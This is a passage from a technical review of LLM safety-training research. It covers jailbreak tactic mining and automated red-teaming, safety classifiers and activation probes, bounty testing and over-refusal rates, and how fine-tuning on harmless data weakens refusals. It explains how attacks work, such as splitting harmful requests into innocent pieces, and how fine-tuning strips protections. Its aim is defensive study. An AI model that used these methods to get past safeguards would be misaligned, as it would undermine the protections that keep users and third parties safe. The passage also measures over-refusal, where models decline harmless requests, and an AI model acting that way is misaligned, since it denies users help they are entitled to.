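A model learns whatever features of a prompt predict the right response. In harmful training prompts, the wording often predicts a refusal as well as the intent does. Suppose a model gives each prompt a score and refuses if the score is above 0.5. The score increases by $w_s$ if the prompt contains the word "steal", and by $w_h$ if the user wants help to harm someone. Each training example then constrains the two weights.

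| Prompt | Right response | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| How do I steal a car? | Refuse | $w_s + w_h > 0.5$ |
| How do I bake bread? | Answer | None |
| How do I steal second base in baseball? | Answer | $w_s < 0.5$ |
| How do I take a car without the owner knowing? | Refuse | $w_h > 0.5$ |

A developer who mixes harmful prompts with ordinary ones gets only the top two rows. Setting $w_s$ to 1 and $w_h$ to 0 fits them perfectly, but the model then refuses the baseball question and helps the thief who avoids the word "steal". Training that starts from zero would raise both weights equally, because the two features always occur together in those rows, and with both weights at 1 the model would still refuse the baseball question. Adding the baseball example to the training data forces the weight on the word down, and adding the last example forces the weight on harm up.

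An attack style can become a cue for refusal, just as the word "steal" can. If every role-play prompt in the safety data ends in a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing all role-play.

### Mining tactics from real conversations

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built WildJailbreak, an open dataset that includes both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. It remains in use. Chang and colleagues drew on it for their original safety data, and Cao and colleagues drew on it for ReSA.

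Jiang and colleagues looked for more varied attacks than researchers had invented by studying what ordinary users had tried. They searched two public logs of chatbot conversations and took the single-turn exchanges that a moderation tool had flagged. They then kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model.

Researchers read about 200 prompts from a collection of users' prompts and defined 35 jailbreak tactics. GPT-4 then extracted the plain request from every prompt in the collection and listed the tactics around it, including new ones. It found 105,438 instances of tactics, and grouping them by definition produced 5,688 clusters. The new tactics included wrapping a harmful request in humour or in a content warning. The users' prompts contained an average of 6.3 tactics each, compared with about 2 in three existing safety datasets.

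The method then picks several of these tactics at random and has a language model combine them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two filters discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how many different attacks a method could find. Let $\text{ASR}^{@i}$ be the share of harmful requests for which a method finds $i$ distinct successful prompts in 30 tries. Two prompts count as distinct if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. The score is the average

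$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\text{ASR}^{@i}.$$

A method that always finds one successful prompt but never a second scores 20% on the diversity measure. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from human-written jailbreaks, scored 19.4% on the chat model Vicuna, although its ordinary attack success rate (ASR) was 89.3%. On GPT-4, WildTeaming and an attack that uses a second model to refine prompts had almost the same ASR (79.9% and 78.6%), but WildTeaming scored 60.1% for diversity and the other attack 44.9%.

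### Making variety part of the search

WildTeaming gets variety from random combinations, whereas Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) searches for it deliberately. It uses a quality-diversity method, which looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen ways.

The method keeps a grid of prompts organized by risk category and attack style. At each step, a language model rewrites a prompt from the grid to fit a particular cell. A judge compares the new prompt with the one already in that cell and keeps the more effective one. The grid keeps a place for every combination of category and style, whereas a search for effectiveness alone might return many versions of a single trick. However, the search covers only the categories and styles chosen for the grid.

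Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report mixed results from training on attacks generated by automated red-teaming at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it for new ones. Adding these attacks to the training data improved one set of safety classifiers, but they left such data out of a later set because the supposedly harmless examples from the same process were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels unreliable. In preliminary experiments, they also fine-tuned a language model on attacks that had succeeded against it, but what it learned did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code.

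### What each part of WildJailbreak adds

WildJailbreak has 262,000 examples in four parts:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories, each paired with a refusal that explains itself.
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that sound harmful or touch on sensitive subjects, paired with answers.
- 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts, made by rewriting the plain harmful requests with two to seven tactics each.
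- 78,706 adversarial harmless prompts, made by rewriting the plain harmless requests in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues mixed 50,000 examples of each kind with 300,000 general instruction examples, with refusals removed from the latter. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on the mixture, then repeated the training without some of the four parts. The table shows ASR on plain HarmBench requests, on well-known human-written jailbreak templates, and on new prompts made with WildTeaming. The over-refusal columns cover plain harmless prompts from XSTest and harmless prompts disguised as jailbreaks. General ability is scored from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

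| Safety data added | ASR, plain | ASR, templates | ASR, WildTeaming | Over-refusal, plain | Over-refusal, disguised | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 5.84 |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.29 |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% | 6.06 |
| Both plain parts | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 6.21 |
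| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 6.08 |
| Both adversarial parts | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 6.16 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% | 6.15 |

Models whose jailbreak-style training prompts were all harmful refused more than half of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, apparently because they had learned to refuse the style. The same models refused at most 10% of plain harmless prompts, so a test using only those would have missed the problem.

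The plain and adversarial parts of the training data protected against different inputs. Training on plain prompts left an attack success rate of 57.5% on WildTeaming attacks, as expected from the coverage argument. A model trained only on adversarial prompts still answered about a fifth of plain harmful requests.

The harmless examples may even have made the model harder to jailbreak. Adding adversarial harmless prompts to the adversarial harmful ones cut the attack success rate of the human-written templates from 44.3% to 16.0%. This fits the idea that paired examples teach a model to judge the request instead of its framing. But the paired set was presumably twice as large, so the improvement could also come from the extra data.

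The training prompts and the WildTeaming test attacks used tactics from the same 500 clusters, so the 1.7% attack success rate (ASR) on those attacks does not measure resistance to unseen attack styles. The 14.0% ASR on templates is a better guide to that resistance, though some users in the mined conversations had probably tried similar templates.

More safety data does not always help. When Jiang and colleagues used three existing public datasets instead, the ASR on plain requests was 66.0%, higher than with no safety data at all. They suggest that the responses in these datasets were often only the better of two and not good enough to imitate. WildJailbreak is not necessarily the best choice either, since Chang and colleagues measured a lower ASR with a replacement set without it.

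### How many examples are enough?

Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of WildJailbreak data. The last column of the table gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Examples | ASR, plain | ASR, WildTeaming | Over-refusal, plain | Over-refusal, disguised | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 5.84 | 49.5% |
| 20,000 | 6.9% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.4% | 6.21 | 49.2% |
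| 80,000 | 4.4% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 6.08 | 49.5% |
| 200,000 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.29 | 49.7% |

The first 20,000 examples brought most of the improvement. Another 180,000 lowered ASR on plain requests from 6.9% to 3.1%, but that is a drop of only six successes, from 11 to 5, on a test of 159 requests. Over-refusal did not grow with the size of the safety set, unlike in Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' experiments, where every preferred response declined a harmful request. The harmless half of WildJailbreak is a plausible reason for this difference, although the two studies also started from different models and used different training methods.

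General ability changed little. The largest set lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 35% to 33% and a truthfulness score from 50.8% to 48.2%, while the MT-Bench score rose. Each row comes from a single model, so differences of this size may be noise.

### Fifty examples of safety reasoning

Cao and colleagues found that 500 examples of drafting and checking an answer worked about as well as 80,000. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) used even fewer examples, on models that write out their reasoning before answering. One of these models was s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 1,000 worked problems in science and maths. It complied with most harmful requests, often after inventing an innocent reason for them.

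Yong and Bach retrained the model from the same starting point with 50 more examples. Each example contains reasoning about whether to help with a request, based on AI companies' published policies. They did the same with a Llama model. The table gives ASR on StrongREJECT requests, asked plainly and with three kinds of attack, and on WildJailbreak prompts. The judge, GPT-5, counted a response as harmful if it contained even one useful detail.

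| Test | Qwen, before | Llama, before | Qwen, with 50 examples | Llama, with 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Change of tense | 88.6% | 89.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Attacker starts the reply | 92.1% | 93.8% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 94.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

The 50 examples contained no jailbreaks, so all the attacks in the table were new to the models, but ASR still fell by about 70 points or more on every test. So few examples were enough partly because the models had already learned to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR below 5% on plain requests before its training on science and maths, so the 50 examples mainly had to preserve its existing refusals. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, started from a base model that had never learned to refuse.

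Adding more examples of the same kind gave little further protection. A Llama model trained on all 1,000 safety examples had an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.4% on WildJailbreak, close to the 24.6% with 50 examples. The comparison is not exact because the model trained on 1,000 examples received them after its reasoning training instead of during it. Yong and Bach conclude that safety reasoning data needs to include adversarial prompts as well as plain ones. RECAP, which trains models on flawed reasoning, reached an ASR of 11.3%.

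The method adds 5% more training examples, and accuracy on science and maths questions did not fall. Over-refusal is harder to judge, because tests of reasoning and harmful requests would not detect it. Yong and Bach found that the safety examples made the Qwen model less compliant, according to a measure based on its activations, so it might also refuse more harmless requests.

### Separate classifiers and varied synthetic data

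A company that runs its own model can screen prompts and responses instead of relying on the model to refuse. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers to do this. They focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a subject, because someone planning a complex crime would need many correct answers.

Their training data starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes prompts and responses for each category. Automated transformations then multiply these examples through translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of them, so the data covers each harmful subject in many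 forms.

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations not in the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The researchers tuned the classifiers' two thresholds on their jailbreak dataset, which may slightly overstate the improvement, but tuning only two numbers is unlikely to cause much overfitting.

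They also varied the number of transformations in the training data, apparently while keeping the amount of data at a quarter of the full set. Classifiers trained with more transformations generally caught more attacks. This is some of the more direct evidence that varying the form of training examples helps even without adding data, though it concerns classifiers rather than models trained to refuse.

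The permitted categories mattered just as much. When Sharma and colleagues removed the examples written from the permitted list but kept a general pool of harmless text, the classifiers became more than 40% less robust. Harmless examples can greatly affect how well a classifier catches attacks because the developer has to set the blocking threshold high enough to let ordinary users' questions through. Suppose harmless chemistry questions score up to 0.9. The threshold then has to be above 0.9, so an attack that scores 0.8 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the questions' scores to 0.3 at most, a threshold of 0.4 lets them through and still blocks the attack.

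An earlier prototype shows how much over-refusal can distort a test of robustness. Sharma and colleagues offered rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against it, and testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding one. But the prototype blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The later chemical-weapons classifiers added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, most of which probably had nothing to do with chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry questions from users of another chatbot and wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

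### Training on internal representations

Every attack style has to work through the model's activations, so some methods train on those directly. Latent adversarial training, which Casper and others proposed in 2024, returns to the older idea of a small perturbation but applies it inside the model:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; L(\theta, x, y, \delta).$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is the desired refusal and $\delta$ is a change to the activations. The loss $L$ measures how far the model with parameters $\theta$ is from giving that refusal. The inner step finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite it. The developer needs harmful requests and refusals, but not a list of ways to disguise the requests. An unfamiliar jailbreak should fail if its effect on the activations resembles a change used in training.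 This isn't guaranteed, because a complete rewrite of a prompt may move the activations much further than $\varepsilon$.

Circuit breaking, which Zou and others introduced in 2024, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. The choice of harmless text matters here too, since the model could otherwise become unable to answer innocent questions on nearby subjects. Circuit breaking gave some protection in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. Both methods need extra computing during training but none when the model runs. Sharma and colleagues consider it unclear whether either method alone could match their classifiers against universal jailbreaks.

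A linear probe reads the activations without changing the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained one on Claude Sonnet 4 to estimate the probability that an exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ combines the activations from every layer at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. During training, they averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not mark a whole reply as harmful. The training data was synthetic, like that of the earlier classifiers, and using more than a quarter of it brought no improvement.

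Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges from people whose attempts were not in the training data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. It also takes very little compute to run. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

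### Reading the whole exchange at lower cost

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers checked prompts and responses separately. Further testing showed that attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. These attacks also made the model less useful. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

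Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the prompt and response together. They then reduced the compute it required by having a classifier that uses less compute, and later a probe, decide which exchanges needed further checking. The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

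| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

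If the original system added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the newest one would add less than 1%. The added cost is low because the probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the scores from both, which catches more attacks than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. That is better evidence of an improvement, but the systems guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed during the testing.

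Cunningham and colleagues went from two classifiers to one by giving their standard prompt classifier the response as well as the prompt. They did no special training for this, so more varied training data does not explain the change.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the two systems that need less compute, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest one. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version that combines a small classifier with a larger one, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

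## Can later fine-tuning on harmless data undo the protection?

Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. In 2023, Qi and others reported that about 100 harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca, a set of 52,000 everyday requests with answers, also weakened it. In 2024, He and others looked for the harmless examples that weaken refusals most. They ranked Alpaca's examples by how closely a model's internal representations of them resembled those of 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on the top 100, most of which were answers in list form, significantly weakened its refusals.

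### How harmless examples weaken refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ is the desired answer and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives it. If every $y_i$ is a helpful answer, the updates reward answering and nothing penalises the model for losing its refusals.

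In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the attack success rate rose to 85.7%. A comparison model trained on science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after similar fine-tuning.

They found that fine-tuning had overridden the refusals without erasing them. At each layer $\ell$, they estimated how strongly the model favoured refusal words $R$ over compliance words $C$ as it prepared to write its first word:

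$$m_\ell = \max_{t\in R} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t\in C} z_\ell(t),$$

where $z_\ell(t)$ is the score for word $t$. Before fine-tuning, this margin became positive near the output, so the model refused. Afterwards the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. To take invented numbers, if the refusal score slips from 12 to 11 while the compliance score climbs from 9 to 14, the margin goes from 3 to −3 even though the refusal signal is nearly as strong as before.

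This helps explain why the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without further training.

Guo and colleagues trace the weakness to the last layers. They measured how sensitive refusals are to changes in one part of the model with

$$A = \max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v\cdot g_i)^2,$$

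where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the $i$-th refusal and $v$ is a direction in which the parameters could move. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, $A$ was 11.2 times as high in one component of the final layer. For answers to science questions it was only 1.2 times as high. A small parameter change in the worst direction would therefore shift the log-probability of a refusal about $\sqrt{11.2} \approx 3.3$ times as much as before. But this may be partly a result of the lost refusals and not their cause, because gradients generally grow when a model gives the target response a lower probability.

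An older explanation is that a few unusual examples push the parameters in directions that conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues compared the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random selection. All three did similar damage, so removing the most conflicting examples would not have protected these models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that harmless examples that weaken safety can also pass through toxicity filters. It lists several competing explanations for the damage, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply and that it mainly affects a small share of the parameters.

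### Do narrow datasets do more damage?

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the top 100 examples from He and others did so much damage because they were similar to each other, rather than because they resembled harmful data. They used Llama 2 7B Chat's representations to sort Alpaca into 20 clusters, chose a cluster of requests for lists, such as three tips for staying healthy, and drew 100 random examples from it. They did the same with Dolly, a set of questions with human-written answers.

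The table shows harmfulness, the share of the model's responses to harmful requests that an automated judge labelled unsafe. Harmfulness rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 75% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples.

| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for resemblance to harmful data | 40.67% | 52.33% |
| Drawn from one narrow cluster | 56.33% | 68.67% |

With 20 examples per update and five passes through the data, the model needed only 25 updates to reach these levels.

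The narrow clusters did more damage in both datasets, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of narrowness. The comparison set from Alpaca was also mostly lists, and the figures include no random sample of 100 examples. The Dolly cluster seems to be mostly short lists and sorting tasks, such as naming the four oceans, so the list format could still explain the damage. Guo and colleagues' random samples also did severe damage, so a dataset does not have to be narrow to weaken the protection.

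Comparing whole datasets shows no clear link between how narrow the data is and how much fine-tuning weakens the protection. SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries, trains a single skill, whereas Alpaca covers many. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned five safety-trained models on each dataset. SAMSum did less damage than Alpaca to three of the models and more to the other two. Alpaca is also more than three times as large, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of narrowness.

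### Safety data that resembles the later task

In their main experiment, Hsiung and colleagues varied the original safety data. Companies rarely publish this data, so the researchers trained their own models from the base version of Llama 2 7B. They used 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by Llama 2 7B Chat.

For each later task $T$, they ranked every safety example $z$ by its average similarity to the task's examples:

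$$s(z)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\bigl(f(z),f(t)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the final layer's activations at the last token of the response, taken from a model without safety training. They trained separate models on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar examples, the same number of least similar ones, and a random selection. Then they fine-tuned each model on the later task.

The table gives harmfulness in percent for Llama 2 7B. The row with a defence covers models whose later fine-tuning data included 3% safety examples.

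| Later task | All 7,774 | 5,000 similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 dissimilar | 1,000 similar | 1,000 random | 1,000 dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3.33 | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 21.67 | 21.67 | 21.33 |
| Alpaca | 32.33 | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 | 48.33 | 56.33 | 45.33 |
| Alpaca, with defence | 21.67 | 27.67 | 23.00 | 17.33 | 32.67 | 30.67 | 29.00 |
| SAMSum | 29.67 | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 | 55.00 | 48.67 | 47.67 |
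| 100 lists | 69.67 | 74.33 | 72.67 | 71.67 | 78.33 | 77.00 | 76.67 |
| 100 harmful examples | 64.00 | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 | 76.67 | 76.33 | 76.33 |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca without a defence, harmfulness was 44.67% for the model with 5,000 similar safety examples and 39.67% for the one with 5,000 dissimilar examples. The scores are multiples of a third of a point, which fits a test of 300 prompts. If so, the 5-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, not counting any variation between training runs.

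The full safety set did better than either, at 32.33%. It contains all 5,000 dissimilar examples plus the 2,774 that most resemble Alpaca, so adding the similar examples appears to have helped. Developers therefore shouldn't discard safety data just because it resembles a later task.

The two sets of 5,000 also share 2,226 examples, because the whole pool has only 7,774. This overlap probably makes the effect of similarity look smaller than it is. The sets of 1,000 do not overlap, but they differed by only 3 points on Alpaca, and the random set did worse than both.

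Hsiung and colleagues report a reduction in harmfulness of up to 10.33 points. This matches their result for Llama 2 7B on Alpaca with the defence, where the scores were 27.67% and 17.33%. They found the same gap without a defence when they fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on SAMSum (80.33% against 70.00%). Their results also include a larger gap of 20 points, for Gemma 2 2B on SAMSum with 1,000 safety examples.

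The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size in any one test. Across five models, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 0.6B, dissimilar safety data gave lower harmfulness in 51 of 52 comparisons, though these are not all independent because many of the models share a starting point. In some models, part of the gap existed before any later fine-tuning. At that stage, Llama 2 13B had a harmfulness of 16.67% with 5,000 similar examples and 10.33% with dissimilar ones.

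The exception was Llama 2 7B trained on 5,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples without a defence. Harmfulness was 67.00% after similar safety data and 69.67% after dissimilar data. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the choice of safety data helped little against openly harmful training. In a separate run with 1,000 safety examples, harmfulness passed 70% within five updates with either safety set.

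### Low similarity is not diversity

Hsiung and colleagues did not measure how diverse their safety sets were, and a set chosen for low similarity to the later task is not necessarily diverse. Suppose safety prompts sit at each whole number on a line from 0 to 10, and the later task sits at 10. The five least similar prompts are those at 0 through 4, which cover less than half of the line. A set at 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 is more varied but, on average, more similar to the task.

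Similarity also depends on the task. Safety data far from Alpaca may be close to SAMSum, and a company that releases a general model cannot know what its customers will train it on. The random sets are probably the experiment's closest match to varied safety data, since they sample the whole pool. With 5,000 examples, the random set scored between the similar and dissimilar sets on most tasks.

### Answers from one model, several models or people

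*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) tested fine-tuning data with the same questions but answers from different sources. Schaffelder and Gatt took about 13,500 questions from Dolly and used the original human answers, answers from a single Llama 3.1 model, or answers from four models that each covered a quarter of the questions. The answering models came in three sizes: small (7 to 10 billion parameters), medium (70 to 123 billion) and large (such as GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1). They fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.1 on these answers.

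The test used 886 plain harmful requests and 1,120 disguised ones, made by combining 40 requests with 28 jailbreak templates. Schaffelder and Gatt had Llama-3.1-70B rate each response for harm from 1 (safe or a refusal) to 5 (detailed help that violates Meta's usage policy). The table gives the share of responses rated 4 or 5 for harm and the average quality, also rated from 1 to 5, of responses to the disguised requests.

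| Source of answers | 8B, plain | 8B, disguised | 8B, quality | 70B, plain | 70B, disguised | 70B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3% | 38.0% | 4.46 | 5.5% | 14.1% | 3.56 |
| People | 47.2% | 54.5% | 2.70 | 23.7% | 48.4% | 3.08 |
| One small model | 3.9% | 66.3% | 4.39 | 7.7% | 64.1% | 4.30 |
| Four small models | 2.1% | 59.4% | 4.10 | 1.9% | 39.6% | 3.81 |
| One medium model | – | – | – | 5.9% | 21.9% | 3.69 |
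| Four medium models | – | – | – | 4.5% | 28.8% | 3.69 |
| One large model | – | – | – | 3.5% | 30.1% | 3.69 |
| Four large models | – | – | – | 6.0% | 50.8% | 4.16 |

Fine-tuning on model-written answers barely changed the results on plain requests but made them much worse on disguised ones. Testing the 8B model only with plain requests would have shown a rise from 1.3% to 3.9% and missed the rise from 38.0% to 66.3% on disguised ones.

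Training on human answers weakened protection against plain requests the most, but it also greatly lowered the quality of the responses. One response to a request for help with stealing from an office was a list of more than 50 repetitive suggestions. For the 8B models, 39.4% of all responses to disguised requests were rated at least 4 for both harm and quality. If each model gave the same number of responses, the published shares imply that about 20% of responses were both harmful and well written after training on human answers, compared with about 57% after training on answers from one small model and 46% after training on answers from four.

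The effect of using several sources depended on the size of the models that wrote the answers. For the 70B model on disguised requests, using four small models instead of one lowered the share of very harmful responses by 25 percentage points. Using four medium models raised it by 7 points, and four large ones raised it by 21. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models each have their own well-developed way of handling safety, so mixing their answers sends conflicting signals.

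Another explanation is that the single source was always a Llama model, from the same family as the models being trained. In the medium case, the 70B model was learning from its own answers, which would probably change it very little. Adding sources therefore made the data both more varied and less like the model's own writing. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate diversity from other differences between the sources.

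The human answers were more varied than the model-written ones in wording and meaning, according to Self-BLEU and average embedding distance. They were also the hardest for the models to predict. Their median perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was 7.04, compared with 1.32 for the 8B model's own answers. Learning to write like people probably required larger changes to the model, which could explain the lost refusals better than variety does.

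### Which dataset features predict a loss of safety?

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for dataset features that predict how much fine-tuning weakens a model's protection. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on six datasets and tested each resulting model with three automated attacks.

| Fine-tuning data | Average ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
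| None | 18.8% | – |
| Engineering | 20.0% | +1.2 |
| Alpaca | 20.4% | +1.6 |
| Legal | 21.7% | +2.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | +2.9 |
| Harmful set 1 | 42.5% | +23.7 |
| Harmful set 2 | 61.7% | +42.9 |

The changes for the four ordinary datasets are tiny. The published rates are consistent with a test of 80 requests per attack. If so, the largest increase, 2.9 points, is seven more successes in 240 attempts. The results therefore don't show that legal or cybersecurity data is riskier than Alpaca.

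Pandey and colleagues then correlated ASR with features of the data. Datasets with longer responses (correlation 0.71), more toxic prompts (0.71) or more toxic responses (0.70) tended to produce more vulnerable models. Greater vocabulary variety in prompts, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number, went with a higher ASR (0.61), while greater variety in responses went with a lower one (−0.71).

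These correlations are weak evidence about variety because two of the six datasets are openly harmful, and any feature that separates those two from the rest will correlate with ASR. The harmful datasets have the longest responses, and long texts repeat more words, so these datasets score lower on vocabulary variety even if their content is equally varied. The published significance levels also match a sample of 18, which counts three attacks on each of six datasets as separate observations. With six independent observations, a correlation of 0.71 has a p-value of about 0.11. The same problem affects Pandey and colleagues' attempt to trace the causal path from each feature to ASR.

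Alpaca added only 1.6 points in Pandey and colleagues' experiments, whereas 100 harmless examples sometimes removed nearly all refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The training method may explain part of the difference. Pandey and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and stopped training early. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the damage from small datasets but protected less as the data grew. Meta's original safety training may also have been more durable than the training that Guo and colleagues' models received.

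### What can a practitioner do?

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data is the best-supported way to preserve the protection. When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B model that had been trained on their full safety set, adding 3% safety examples cut harmfulness from 32.33% to 21.67% with Alpaca and from 29.67% to 2.67% with SAMSum. A model with no earlier safety training reached 31.67% on Alpaca with the same addition, about the same as the 32.33% for the fully safety-trained model without it. Yong and Bach similarly preserved refusals by adding 50 safety examples to 1,000 reasoning problems.

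A variant called Backdoor Enhanced Alignment pairs the added safety examples with a secret string, which the provider includes in the prompt when people use the model. With 1% safety examples, it lowered harmfulness to 3.67% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 2.00% after fine-tuning on SAMSum. The method suits a company that runs the model itself, since anyone who controls the whole prompt can leave the string out.

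Neither defence was enough against openly harmful data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, harmfulness was still 44.33% with ordinary safety examples mixed in and 27.33% with the secret string. Hsiung and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so it would be wise to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as in WildJailbreak.

The fine-tuning data is also worth checking for narrow clusters. Practitioners can embed the examples, group them and measure the share in each group, or use the entropy measure described earlier. If there is a large cluster of near-identical requests, adding safety examples and testing more carefully is a better response than broadening the data. Business data is often narrow for good reason, and no experiment here shows that broadening it would preserve refusals.

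Hsiung and colleagues suggest that providers compare a customer's data with the safety data of several candidate models and fine-tune the model whose safety data is least similar. The comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes on one GPU for datasets the size of theirs, but it requires access to the safety data. If the developer also controls pretraining, rewriting harmful text in the pretraining data can make refusals more durable. *DataShield* (2026) describes other options, such as filtering out examples that weaken safety, freezing the parameters most important for it, or restoring those parameters after fine-tuning.

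Whatever the method, the fine-tuned model needs a new safety test with plain, disguised and harmless requests, because the original model's results no longer apply. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run such experiments only once. It cites one study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one and five passes through the data, and another in which it generally rose with more passes. One run may not be enough, so practitioners with the resources should repeat both the fine-tuning and the test, then compare the results with the original model's, using the same judge for both.
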